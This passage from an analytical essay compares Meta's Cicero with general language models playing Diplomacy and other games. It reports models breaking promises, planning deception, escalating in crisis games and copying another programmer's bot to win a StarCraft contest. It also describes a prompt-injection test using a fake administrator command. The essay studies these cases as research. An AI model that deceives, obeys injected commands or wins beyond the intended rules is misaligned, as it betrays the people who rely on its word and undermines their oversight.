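2. Each model summarises the negotiations, states its intent for the turn, rates its relationship with every other power, and updates its goals. The instructions ask it to include the moves it has agreed to and whether it will carry them out.
3. Each model receives the position and a list of possible orders, writes out its reasoning, and gives its orders.
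4. If an answer is late or invalid, the harness asks again. If that fails too, the unit holds.

The summary in step 2 serves as the model's memory. The instructions tell the model that it will not have the full conversation when it chooses its orders, so it may lose track of any promise it leaves out of the summary.

The relationship ratings run from enemy to ally in five steps. Cicero's value function did not account for broken promises, whereas a general model can lower a rating after a betrayal and use the new rating next turn. But no formula connects the rating to the model's orders, and two powers often rate their relationship differently. GPT-4o rated more than 40% of its relationships lower than the other power did, while Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek matched the other power's rating 60 to 70% of the time.

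### How well they played

For the main comparison, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Games stopped in 1925 if nobody had won. With years counted from 1900, the score is

$$\text{score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + C + W\,(Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

where *Y*<sub>alive</sub> is the last year the player survived (25 for a player who is never eliminated), *C* is the number of centres at that point, and *W* is 1 for an outright win and 0 otherwise. Surviving to 1925 with 14 centres scores 39. Winning in 1920 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

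The table shows seven of the models. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

| Model playing France | Chatbot Arena rating | Diplomacy score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1451 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1420 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1409 | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1316 | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1397 | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1349 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
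| Gemma 3 12B | 1340 | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Models that people rate highly for general use tend to play better, with a correlation of 0.65. The top four models in the table are too close to rank.

These results don't show whether a general model of 2025 could beat Cicero, because neither Cicero nor any human took part and the opponents were weak. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and many of the smaller models ordered their units to hold more than half the time, both weaknesses that a good human player would have exploited.

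Better prompts improved the models' play a lot. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt three times to discourage holding, and the final version included "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE". The share of holds among Mistral Small's orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three games out of ten with the original prompt and nine out of ten with the final one. A change that large is unlikely to be chance, even in a sample this small.

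They found other improvements by replaying a single turn many times, which costs about an eightieth as much as playing whole games. Models gave more successful orders when the prompt repeated the list of possible moves, included twelve worked examples, and left out the orders from earlier turns, which the models had tended to copy. A few sentences in the prompt can turn a general model from a passive player into an aggressive one, whereas Meta's team had to retrain a network or change a number such as the anchor strength to alter how Cicero played.

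Duffy and colleagues also tested whether exchanging messages put o3, the best model, at a disadvantage. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, although other players rated their relationship with o3 unusually well for a power of its size. The researchers suggest that o3's friendships made it reluctant to take territory from allies. But the reported p-values (0.021 and 0.79) imply that the two leads differ by less than one standard error, so the difference may be due to chance.

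### Counting broken promises

To compare promises with orders, the researchers used two copies of GPT-4o as judges. The first picked out promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. If a turn contained several possible promises, it kept only the one it was most confident about. The second read France's orders for that turn and decided whether France had kept the promise. Breaches included attacking the other player after promising peace and failing to give promised support.

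The analysis covered four models, with eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2% on average, and Kimi-K2 broke the largest, 51.2%.

| Model | Defence promises broken | Neutrality promises broken | Attack promises broken | Support promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
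| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

All four models broke most of their promises to attack someone or support a unit, but kept most of their promises to stay out of a conflict. Duffy and colleagues think the models recognize which promises would limit them most and break those.

Some of the 66 to 76% of support promises that went unkept were probably mistakes, and this method can't separate a mistake from a betrayal. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write an order that names the other player's exact move, whereas a promise of neutrality requires no particular order. The standard instructions say that the list of possible orders leaves out supports for other powers' units, so the model has to work those out from the map. General models also got support orders wrong more often than any other kind. The first two columns are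 better evidence about honesty, and the models differ more there, with Kimi-K2 breaking defence promises more than twice as often as Gemini.

The judges are another weak point. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time, but all three were GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness, so their agreement shows that GPT-4o is fairly consistent but not that it is accurate. In the human games with Cicero, experts had checked the automatic count by hand. These rates also aren't comparable to the 0.8% of Cicero's messages that contained a broken commitment, because they are shares of promises rather than of all messages.

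The designers also encouraged this behaviour with a system prompt that tells each model to achieve "world domination" and expand aggressively. In the launch note, Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, the makers say they wanted to see whether a model "was able to lie and betray". An early article about the project, Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), claims in its subtitle that the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". The later benchmark gives little support to this claim. Of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its word most often, and it scored within about a point of Kimi-K2, which kept its word least often.

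### Messages that work as commands

In another experiment, the researchers set up a position in 1920 in which Turkey had four centres and every other power rated it an enemy. A model playing Turkey had one turn of negotiation to improve those relationships, using a method the researchers assigned. Mistral Small played all the other powers. The researchers counted a success when another power changed its rating of Turkey from "enemy" to anything better.

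Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved very little. Lies, which worked 11% of the time, and apologies both did better than reasoned argument. For the last method, the researchers gave Turkey a fake administrator's command to paste into its messages. The command, which told the recipient to obey and reply, "Yes, my liege," succeeded 31% of the time and moved the ratings more than twice as far as the best ordinary method.

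The experiment targeted only one model, and a small one, so stronger models may be much harder to fool. It also measured ratings, which do not necessarily change a player's orders. But the weakness comes from the design of general models, which read their instructions and their rivals' messages in the same stream of text and have to work out which is which. Cicero's planner used messages only as evidence of what people would do next, so it would have treated even a strange message, such as a command to obey, the same way.

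### Planning what others will believe

The models in the promise study date from mid-2025, and newer ones are much better at games of this kind. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which a few evil players know one another and try to stay hidden while the good players vote on whom to execute. In each of 386 games, copies of one model played as the good team and copies of another played as the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored about 430 Elo points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which corresponds to winning about 92% of games between them.

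The games show what kind of deception a general model can plan. The rankings measure who wins, and the evil side can hardly win without lying, so they don't indicate how often a model would lie if honesty were a real option.

In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team. Its leader, the Demon, was pretending to hold a role that can detect evil players. A teammate whose power would keep working after death privately proposed that the Demon accuse them of being evil. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them then used a real power to confirm that the dead player had been evil. This made the Demon's claimed role seem real, and the Demon was the most trusted player until evil won.

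In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played an evil character who would inherit the Demon's role if the Demon died. It noted in its private reasoning that the "town wouldn't have any way to know". It publicly called for the Demon's execution and named a player to execute next if the game continued. That player was good, and executing them would win the game for evil.

Cicero could not have planned either trick, because it considered a message's effects only within the current turn. Both tricks depend on what several players will conclude days later from evidence they do not yet have.

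In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) directly compared models' public signals with their actions. He had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. The models could signal one action and then take another.

Claude's signals almost always matched its actions while the stakes were low. Once a conflict had escalated, it regularly went further than it had announced. Before one such step it wrote that its rivals "likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses". GPT-5.2 mostly did what it said and avoided escalation, and its opponents learned to exploit this. In games with a deadline, however, it could suddenly launch a large nuclear attack. One of these attacks destroyed Gemini shortly after it had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces.

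Twenty-one games are too few to establish a fixed character for each model, and a simulated crisis may bring out behaviour that ordinary use would not. Still, Payne's results show the risk of testing models only in calm conditions, since someone who compared words and actions only in the early turns would have judged both Claude and GPT-5.2 reliable. The Diplomacy-playing agents that DeepMind tuned to cheat despite the threat of punishment similarly kept nearly every contract until breaking one could decide the game.

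### Checking a plan in orders and a plan in prose

Cicero's intent came before the message, while in the harness of Duffy and colleagues the model states its "intent" after negotiations are over. The model may have had a plan while writing its messages, and its goals and diary may hint at one, but it doesn't have to write down its moves beforehand.

Suppose France promises Italy that it will stay out of Rome, then orders an army from Tuscany to Rome. If Cicero is playing France, an overseer can look up the intent behind the promise. If the intent was to hold in Tuscany, the promise was honest and Cicero changed its plan later. If the intent was to move to Rome, the language model contradicted its instructions and the filter missed it. If a general model is playing France, it might write in its summary that it intends to take Rome despite the promise. The overseer then knows that the breach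 was deliberate, but not whether the model meant the promise when it made it.

| What an overseer wants to know | Cicero | General model in the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Did the message fit the plan when the player sent it? | Compare the message with the intent behind it | No record of the planned moves at that moment |
| Did the plan change afterwards? | Compare earlier intents with the final orders | Compare the stated intent with the final orders, which misses changes during the negotiations |
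| Did the recorded plan produce the orders? | Yes, because Cicero played the last move it had planned | Not necessarily, because the model chooses its orders in a separate step |
| What was the reason for the move? | Expected scores for each move, but no reasons in words | Whatever the model wrote, which may be incomplete |

The third row matters most. The same calculation produced Cicero's plan and chose its orders, so the two could differ only if the planner ran again. A general model's stated intent is text that it reads before choosing its orders. This text probably influences the choice, but the orders need not follow it and can depend on considerations that the model never wrote down.

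One of Kimi-K2's games shows how much this can leave unexplained. Playing France in the fall of 1906, it threatened Italy with an all-out attack unless Italy withdrew two armies, and offered peace if it did. Italy complied, but France invaded in the spring of 1908. In the diary entry that Duffy and colleagues quote, Kimi-K2 notes that the army in Tuscany "is positioned to threaten Italy" and that moving it to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings, but doesn't mention the agreement. The researchers call the invasion a calculated betrayal. Kimi-K2 may have decided that the promise no longer mattered, or the promise may have dropped out of its summaries, and the entry is consistent with either explanation.

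Prose can, however, cover things that a list of orders can't, such as motives and long-term promises. The private reasoning that Patel and Payne quote openly describes the deception, including whom it is meant to fool and why it should work. An overseer could step in before the move without having to infer anything from the board, but only if the model writes down what it is going to do and the overseer reads it in time.

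A designer could combine the two approaches by requiring a general model to enter exact orders before every message. A second program could then check the message against those orders, much as Cicero's filter did. But a model that can enter one set of orders and later submit another could still get a false message past the check. To match Cicero's guarantee, the harness would have to play the last orders entered and record every change. Even then, the guarantee would cover only promises about moves.

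### The bot that came from somewhere else

Like Cicero, the models in the harness can affect a game in two ways, by submitting orders and by sending messages. In the fall of 2026, GPT-6 Astra took part in a contest that gave it many more ways to act.

StarSkirmish is an amateur tournament for programs, or bots, that play StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game from the 1990s in which players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time. Each language model has an hour to write a bot in C++ that plays in its place, against the other models' bots and some written by people. All the models' bots must play as the Protoss, one of the game's three factions.

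In early October, GPT-6 Astra was doing badly in StarCraft matches against Claude and a human-written bot called Pluto. According to a Kotaku report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), it then downloaded and played with Stardust, a Protoss bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had written in 2020. Stardust was among the best bots of its time. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, noticed, removed the borrowed code, and let GPT-6 Astra continue.

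Accounts of what happened next disagree. A report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), says McPheeters announced a few hours later that the repaired bot could beat top entrants. Slashdot quotes a post from that Sunday in which he asked whether GPT-6 Astra could avoid losing all of a thousand games, and the follow-up, "The answer was no," from two hours later.

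The organiser's quoted posts are about the code, not the reasoning that led to it, so they don't show whether the model was frustrated and decided to cheat, as the headlines say. Programmers often reuse published code, and a model told to produce a winning bot might have treated Stardust as another library. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, calls the incident innocuous in isolation, and little was at stake. But whatever its reasoning, the model met its goal in a way the organiser had not intended, and he had to examine the code to find this out.

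Cicero had no way to bring in a stronger program, even if doing so would have raised its expected score. GPT-6 Astra could search the internet, copy files and write software, so the rules of StarCraft did not limit how it could try to win. If the same model joined a Diplomacy game through the harness, it could, like Cicero, only send messages and give orders, because the harness accepts nothing else.

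## Whether a planner that models people can be called narrow

GPT-6 Astra would still be a general model if it played Diplomacy through a harness that limited it to sending messages and orders. Cicero is harder to classify, because its language model could discuss almost anything while its planner worked only with moves on a map. In 2022, some people called Cicero narrow and others found it alarming, and they were often talking about different parts of it.

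### Limited to a board game

Bakhtin and colleagues state that any manipulation through Cicero's intents was "limited to plans in a board game", and Cicero's design supports this. The planner could not plan to get a player's password or money, because no set of orders expresses such a plan. An engineer can confirm this by checking the planner's inputs and outputs, without testing its behaviour.

However, the claim covers only planned influence. The language model had also learned from people how to reassure a partner or excuse a silence, and such remarks could affect players in ways that no intent specified. The planner could not direct these remarks towards a goal outside the game.

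Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the claim also doesn't extend to the technique. They note that making a program follow its operator's intentions is undesirable if those intentions are harmful, and they call for more research on safeguards before anyone deploys such systems. Meta is more optimistic on its project page, where it suggests that technology like Cicero's could negotiate on people's behalf. A planner for that job would have to represent prices and contracts, so the limit Bakhtin and colleagues describe would no longer apply.

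### Hand-built for one map

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made a different case for narrowness in *What Does Meta AI's Diplomacy-Winning Cicero Mean for AI?* (2022), an essay also published in Communications of the ACM. They admired the result but pointed out that Cicero's designers had built much of it by hand for this one game. Its training material included thousands of expert ratings and many specially made sets of faulty messages. The Science paper lists 11 kinds of neural network, seven of which ran during play, and only one of those seven wrote messages.

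Marcus and Davis guess that Cicero would need retraining almost from scratch if the game changed slightly, for example to a map of Europe in 1400 or a rule that let forces travel by air. A person could probably cope with either change. Cicero's design makes their guess likely to be right, because the value function takes a fixed grid of 81 locations as input (the 75 regions plus six separate coastlines), and the planner's other networks learned the orders possible on that map. The language model could still write English, but it would have learned nothing about the new places.

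They also compare Cicero with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. Engineers could retrain AlphaZero for a larger Go board with little human labour, because it learns entirely by self-play. Retraining Cicero for a new map would first require people to play 125,000 games on it. Fewer might be enough, since SearchBot learned from about 46,000, but the contrast is sound, because DORA, which learned by self-play, did poorly with human partners.

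Modelling people made Cicero narrower than AlphaZero in one respect. AlphaZero's method works for many board games, while Cicero depended on records of how a particular group of people played on a particular map.

The weakness of this argument is that it concerns only Cicero, which was narrow because of its specialised parts. In *Meta AI announces Cicero*, a forum thread from November 2022, one commenter expected someone to match Cicero within a year or two using a more general model without those parts. Gwern argued in the same thread that larger and often simpler systems tend to overtake hand-built ones. By 2025, general language models could play full-press Diplomacy without being trained for it, so the game doesn't require a narrow player, although nobody has measured these models against Cicero.

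### Cicero as a warning

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson joked in a widely shared post that there was nothing to see, just an AI learning to plan world conquest and betray people. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the post among several alarmed reactions.

Some of the more careful critics did not think Cicero itself was dangerous. One commenter in *Meta AI announces Cicero* saw no alarming gain in ability, but compared the project to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. The commenter asked whether anyone should deliberately train a model to be good at such a game. Doing so produces methods and experience that others can reuse in programs with fewer limits.

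Meta combined many small models so that each made up for the weaknesses of others. Another commenter reasoned that if engineers could build a general system the same way, the narrowness of each part would offer little reassurance about the whole.

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* replies, with low confidence, that Cicero applied known methods to a new game and contained no new insight that markedly advanced strategy or deception. Others in the thread added that academic robotics often combines specialised parts, as Cicero did, without producing anything general. A comment under *On the Diplomacy AI* compared Cicero's broken promises to those in the video game Civilization, where a computer opponent may roll a die and attack despite a peace treaty.

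That comparison understates what Cicero did. A die roll doesn't depend on what the other player says, whereas Cicero could decide to attack because a player had just revealed that they trusted it. But little evidence so far supports the fear that its methods would lead to more dangerous programs. The general models that now play Diplomacy don't use Cicero's planner, and they can deceive other players without it. The critics were right that programs would soon combine planning with talk in much less restricted ways, but those programs came from general training, not Cicero's design.

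### Human models and independent audits

Three years before Cicero, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued more generally in *Thoughts on Human Models* that "human models", meaning any models of people's preferences, thinking or behaviour, carry risks of their own. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with broadly human-level abilities, but Cicero contained several human models in their sense.

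Their main argument is that a system's work is harder to check when the system understands people. Suppose an AGI designs a city's transit network, and people inspect the design before building it. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people find convincing, it may have produced a design that merely looks good to them.

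Suppose, for illustration, that one design in ten is good, and that inspectors approve 90% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones. Two-thirds of the approved designs are then good. If the system learns what inspectors like, and they now approve 40% of the bad designs despite being as careful as before, only one-fifth of the approved designs are good.

Cicero's language model learned to write as people do, and filters then rejected drafts that seemed unlike human messages. A player who judged Cicero by how sincere it sounded was therefore using a test that its designers had trained it to pass. Its orders were a more independent check, because the planner chose them mainly for their expected score, with little regard for how they would look.

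Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so that a small change or mistake could turn one into the other. Cicero's design supports this too. Its value filter used predictions of how Germany would react to a message to discard messages that would help Germany defend itself. The filter removed only the worst drafts, but a small change to the selection rule would have made Cicero always send the draft that helped it most. Another small change would have let the planner give the language model a move that Cicero was not going to play.

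But the harm such a change could do depends on what the human model covers. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a system with a good psychological model could find ways to hide its activities or exploit people's mistakes. Cicero's planner had only predictions of players' orders. If a bug had reversed its value filter, Cicero would have kept the messages that revealed its attacks, which would have helped its opponents.

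Kumar and Garrabrant say their arguments are not decisive, and they list reasons it is hard to do without human models. A system may need a model of people to understand what they want from it, or just to perform well. Full-press Diplomacy is an example of the second reason, since a program has to predict people to cooperate with them. Avoiding human models could also make oversight harder, because a system that people supervise closely is likely to learn about its supervisors.

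One suggestion is that designers should decide early whether to model people at all. Cicero shows that they can also choose which parts of human behaviour to model, and which parts of the program can use that model.

### Five kinds of narrowness, part by part

The table applies the five kinds of narrowness from the opening section to Cicero's main parts. The human-prediction model in the table is the one that supplied the anchor policy.

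| Part | Subject matter | Means of acting | Time horizon | Objective | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Broad: internet text, then Diplomacy messages | Writes drafts in free-form English | One message, which may mention later years | Write what a person might write | Partly broad: its English is useful elsewhere |
| Human-prediction model | Mixed: reads any message but predicts only orders | None directly; informs the planner | Mainly the current turn | Predict what people will order | Narrow: one map and one group of players |
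| Planner | Narrow: orders, positions and scores | Chooses orders and intents, and discards some drafts | Searches one turn, then estimates to the end of the game | Raise Cicero's final score, with a slight preference for moves that fit its conversations | Broad algorithm, but narrow trained parts |
| Value function | Narrow: the board and recent orders | None directly; informs the planner | To the end of the game | Estimate seven final scores | Narrow |
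| Output channels | Broad for messages, narrow for orders | Messages and orders on one website | Until the game ends | Not applicable | Broad for messages, narrow for orders |

The language model and the planner differ most in subject matter. They could pass information to each other only as moves on the map.

Suppose Germany offers to help Cicero in next week's game if Cicero leaves Munich today. The language model might write a warm acceptance, as a person would, and the filters might let it through. The human-prediction model might predict from the exchange that Germany will be friendly this turn. But the planner scores only the current game, which ends in 1908, so it would give no value to help next week and would leave Munich only if doing so helped in the current game.

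Cicero could talk about a wide range of subjects but plan only within a narrow one, so calling the whole program broad would overstate its planning. Calling it narrow would leave out that it spoke fluently with people and that its designers only partly controlled what it said.

### Does persuasion require a general model of minds?

One argument is that a planner that can persuade people cannot be narrow, because persuading them requires understanding what they want, believe and fear, and that understanding would be useful far beyond one game.

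Cicero shows that a planner can manage at least modest persuasion without working out what the other player fears. Its planner needed only the probability of each move Germany might make after a given message. If a threat and a plea each gave Germany a 70% chance of retreating, and the other predicted moves also matched, the planner would treat the two messages as equivalent.

A human player presumably reasons that threatening Germany might win its help or drive it into an alliance with Russia. Marcus and Davis wrote in 2022 that Cicero succeeded "without directly formulating or representing these kinds of thoughts".

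The counterexample has two weaknesses. The language model may have learned a lot about how people think from its training text, and Meta tested the model's messages but not how much it had learned about people. Cicero was also a weak persuader in the 2024 games.

Strong persuasion may still require broad knowledge of people somewhere in a program. But Cicero shows that the planner, the part that can direct such knowledge towards a goal, doesn't need access to all of it.

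### Was Cicero confined because it was a planner?

Cicero planned, dealt with people and stayed within its game. This might suggest that planners naturally keep to their task, and that planning itself is therefore safe. One could test this by keeping the planning algorithm and changing everything around it.

piKL needs a list of possible actions, an anchor policy and a way to score outcomes. None of these has to involve a map of Europe. Besides chess and Go, Bakhtin and colleagues mention Hanabi, a cooperative card game, as another case where piKL predicts strong human players better than imitation alone.

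*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied piKL outside ordinary games. Two of its four authors, Athul Paul Jacob and Gabriele Farina, had worked on Cicero. The goal was to get better answers from language models, which can contradict themselves depending on how a question is asked. A model may pick one answer from a list but rate another as more likely to be correct when it judges them one at a time.

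They turned this disagreement into a game between two players based on the same language model:

1. The game picks "correct" or "incorrect" at random and shows the choice only to the first player, the generator.
2. The generator picks an answer from a fixed list.
3. The second player, the discriminator, sees the answer and guesses whether the instruction was "correct" or "incorrect".
4. Both players score a point if the guess is right.

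This game has the same problem as self-play in Diplomacy, because many conventions work equally well. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the players could use "Nairobi" to mean "correct" and "Honolulu" to mean "incorrect" and still score perfectly. Jacob and colleagues solved this as Meta's team had, by penalising departures from an anchor policy, but their anchor came from the language model's original answers instead of human games.

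Suppose the generator at first gives Chicago 55% and Honolulu 45% when it has to answer correctly. The discriminator thinks Honolulu is correct with 80% probability and Chicago with 30%. Each instruction comes up half the time, so the two answers are worth 0.40 and 0.15 points to the generator. Jacob and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which multiplies the odds of Honolulu by

$$e^{(0.40-0.15)/0.1} = e^{2.5} \approx 12$$

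The generator would then choose Honolulu about 91% of the time if the discriminator's judgments stayed the same. In the actual method, both players adjust over 5,000 rounds, while the language model does not change. On several question-answering tests, a model with 7 billion parameters did better with this method than models with 65 and 540 billion parameters did without it.

This use of piKL has no board, no rivals and no records of human play. So the algorithm Cicero used to plan against people can't be what kept it within Diplomacy. Cicero's limits came from what its designers supplied: its representation of the board, the games it learned from, the score it maximised and the channels it could use.

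Cicero's designers even supplied its assumption about what other players believed. One of Cicero's authors explained in *Meta AI announces Cicero* that the algorithm assumed nobody could tell which player was a program. If players did know, the designers would have to change the range of anchor strengths that the simulated opponents expected from Cicero, so that it played in a more varied and less exploitable way. Cicero could not have discovered that its opponents had been warned and then changed the assumption itself.

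A company could give piKL a list of possible customer replies, records of past sales and an estimate of profit, and the algorithm would plan sales offers instead of Diplomacy moves. Building such a program might still take a lot of work, and Cicero's trained networks would help little. But Cicero's limits are no reason to expect the sales program to make only harmless offers.

The limits on Cicero's planner were nevertheless strong. piKL cannot add a new kind of action to its list or a new quantity to its score, so running it for longer would only have produced better plans for the same game. The limits on what the language model could discuss were much weaker. The team blocked certain words and phrases, web addresses, email addresses and common names. Such filters stop only what their designers have thought of, and they did not stop the excuse about the girlfriend.

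### Carlsmith's three criteria

Whether a planner is narrow is a different question from whether it could be dangerous. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the kind of system he thinks could threaten humanity's future by three properties:

- It has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion.
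- It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- It has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

Cicero did not have advanced capability. It was a strong Diplomacy player, but winning a board game doesn't give anyone much power. Being persuasive might, but people were better at persuasion than Cicero was.

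Cicero had a simple form of agentic planning. It used models of the board and the other players to choose moves in pursuit of a score, then carried them out.

Strategic awareness is the most interesting case, because Diplomacy is a game about gaining power. Cicero's value function estimated what another supply centre would be worth, including how it would help or hurt each rival. Within the game, this was a fairly accurate model of the effects of gaining power, but it covered only armies and fleets on a map, not real people or institutions.

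Cicero's language model had probably learned something about real political power from the internet. That doesn't change the result, because Carlsmith's criterion concerns the models a system uses to make plans, and Cicero's planner could not use that knowledge.

Cicero thus met one of the three criteria, the same one a chess program meets. By this measure, dealing with people did not by itself put Cicero in a more dangerous class. But the criteria don't correspond exactly to narrowness. A program that only persuaded voters might be narrow in subject matter and objective, yet it would have advanced capability if it did this better than any person.

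### Changes that would have widened Cicero

Cicero's designers could have widened its planning in several separate ways.

| Change | Kind of narrowness it would reduce | What the planner could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Let the value function read conversations | Time horizon | Weigh what a broken promise would cost on later turns |
| Add up scores over many games against known opponents | Time horizon and objective | Give up points now to build a reputation |
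| Include tone, reasons and questions in intents | Means of acting | Choose how to persuade someone as well as what to ask for |
| Give it internet access and let it run other software | Means of acting | Look for ways to win outside the rules of the game |
| Have a general language model do the planning | Subject matter and transfer | Consider plans that the designers never listed |

The fourth change matters most when a planner also has broad knowledge. GPT-6 Astra had both when it entered StarSkirmish with another programmer's bot. Cicero's planner could not have used internet access, because it could not represent a web page or a program.

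Valuing trust across games looks like a smaller change, since it would leave the map, the orders and the messages as they were. Suppose a betrayal gains Cicero four points in today's game but makes its victim less helpful afterwards, so that Cicero loses one point in each of the next ten games. A planner that maximizes only today's score will betray the victim, while one that maximizes the total over all eleven games will keep its promise, because the betrayal would lose six points overall.

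The second planner would be a more reliable partner in this case, but it would also be less narrow. Its score would depend on what players remember, whom they tell and how they recognise Cicero next time. It would have a reason to influence any of these it could, for instance by discouraging a victim from warning others. It might also betray only players who were unlikely to play again.

A fixed rule could have made Cicero more reliable without widening its planning. Its designers could have subtracted five points from the value of any move that contradicted an intent behind an earlier message that turn. In the example where Germany's trust made an attack worth 1.8 points more than staying put, Cicero would have kept its word. The program would only have needed to compare two lists of orders, without modeling trust or reputation. But the rule would not have covered promises that a list of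 orders can't express.
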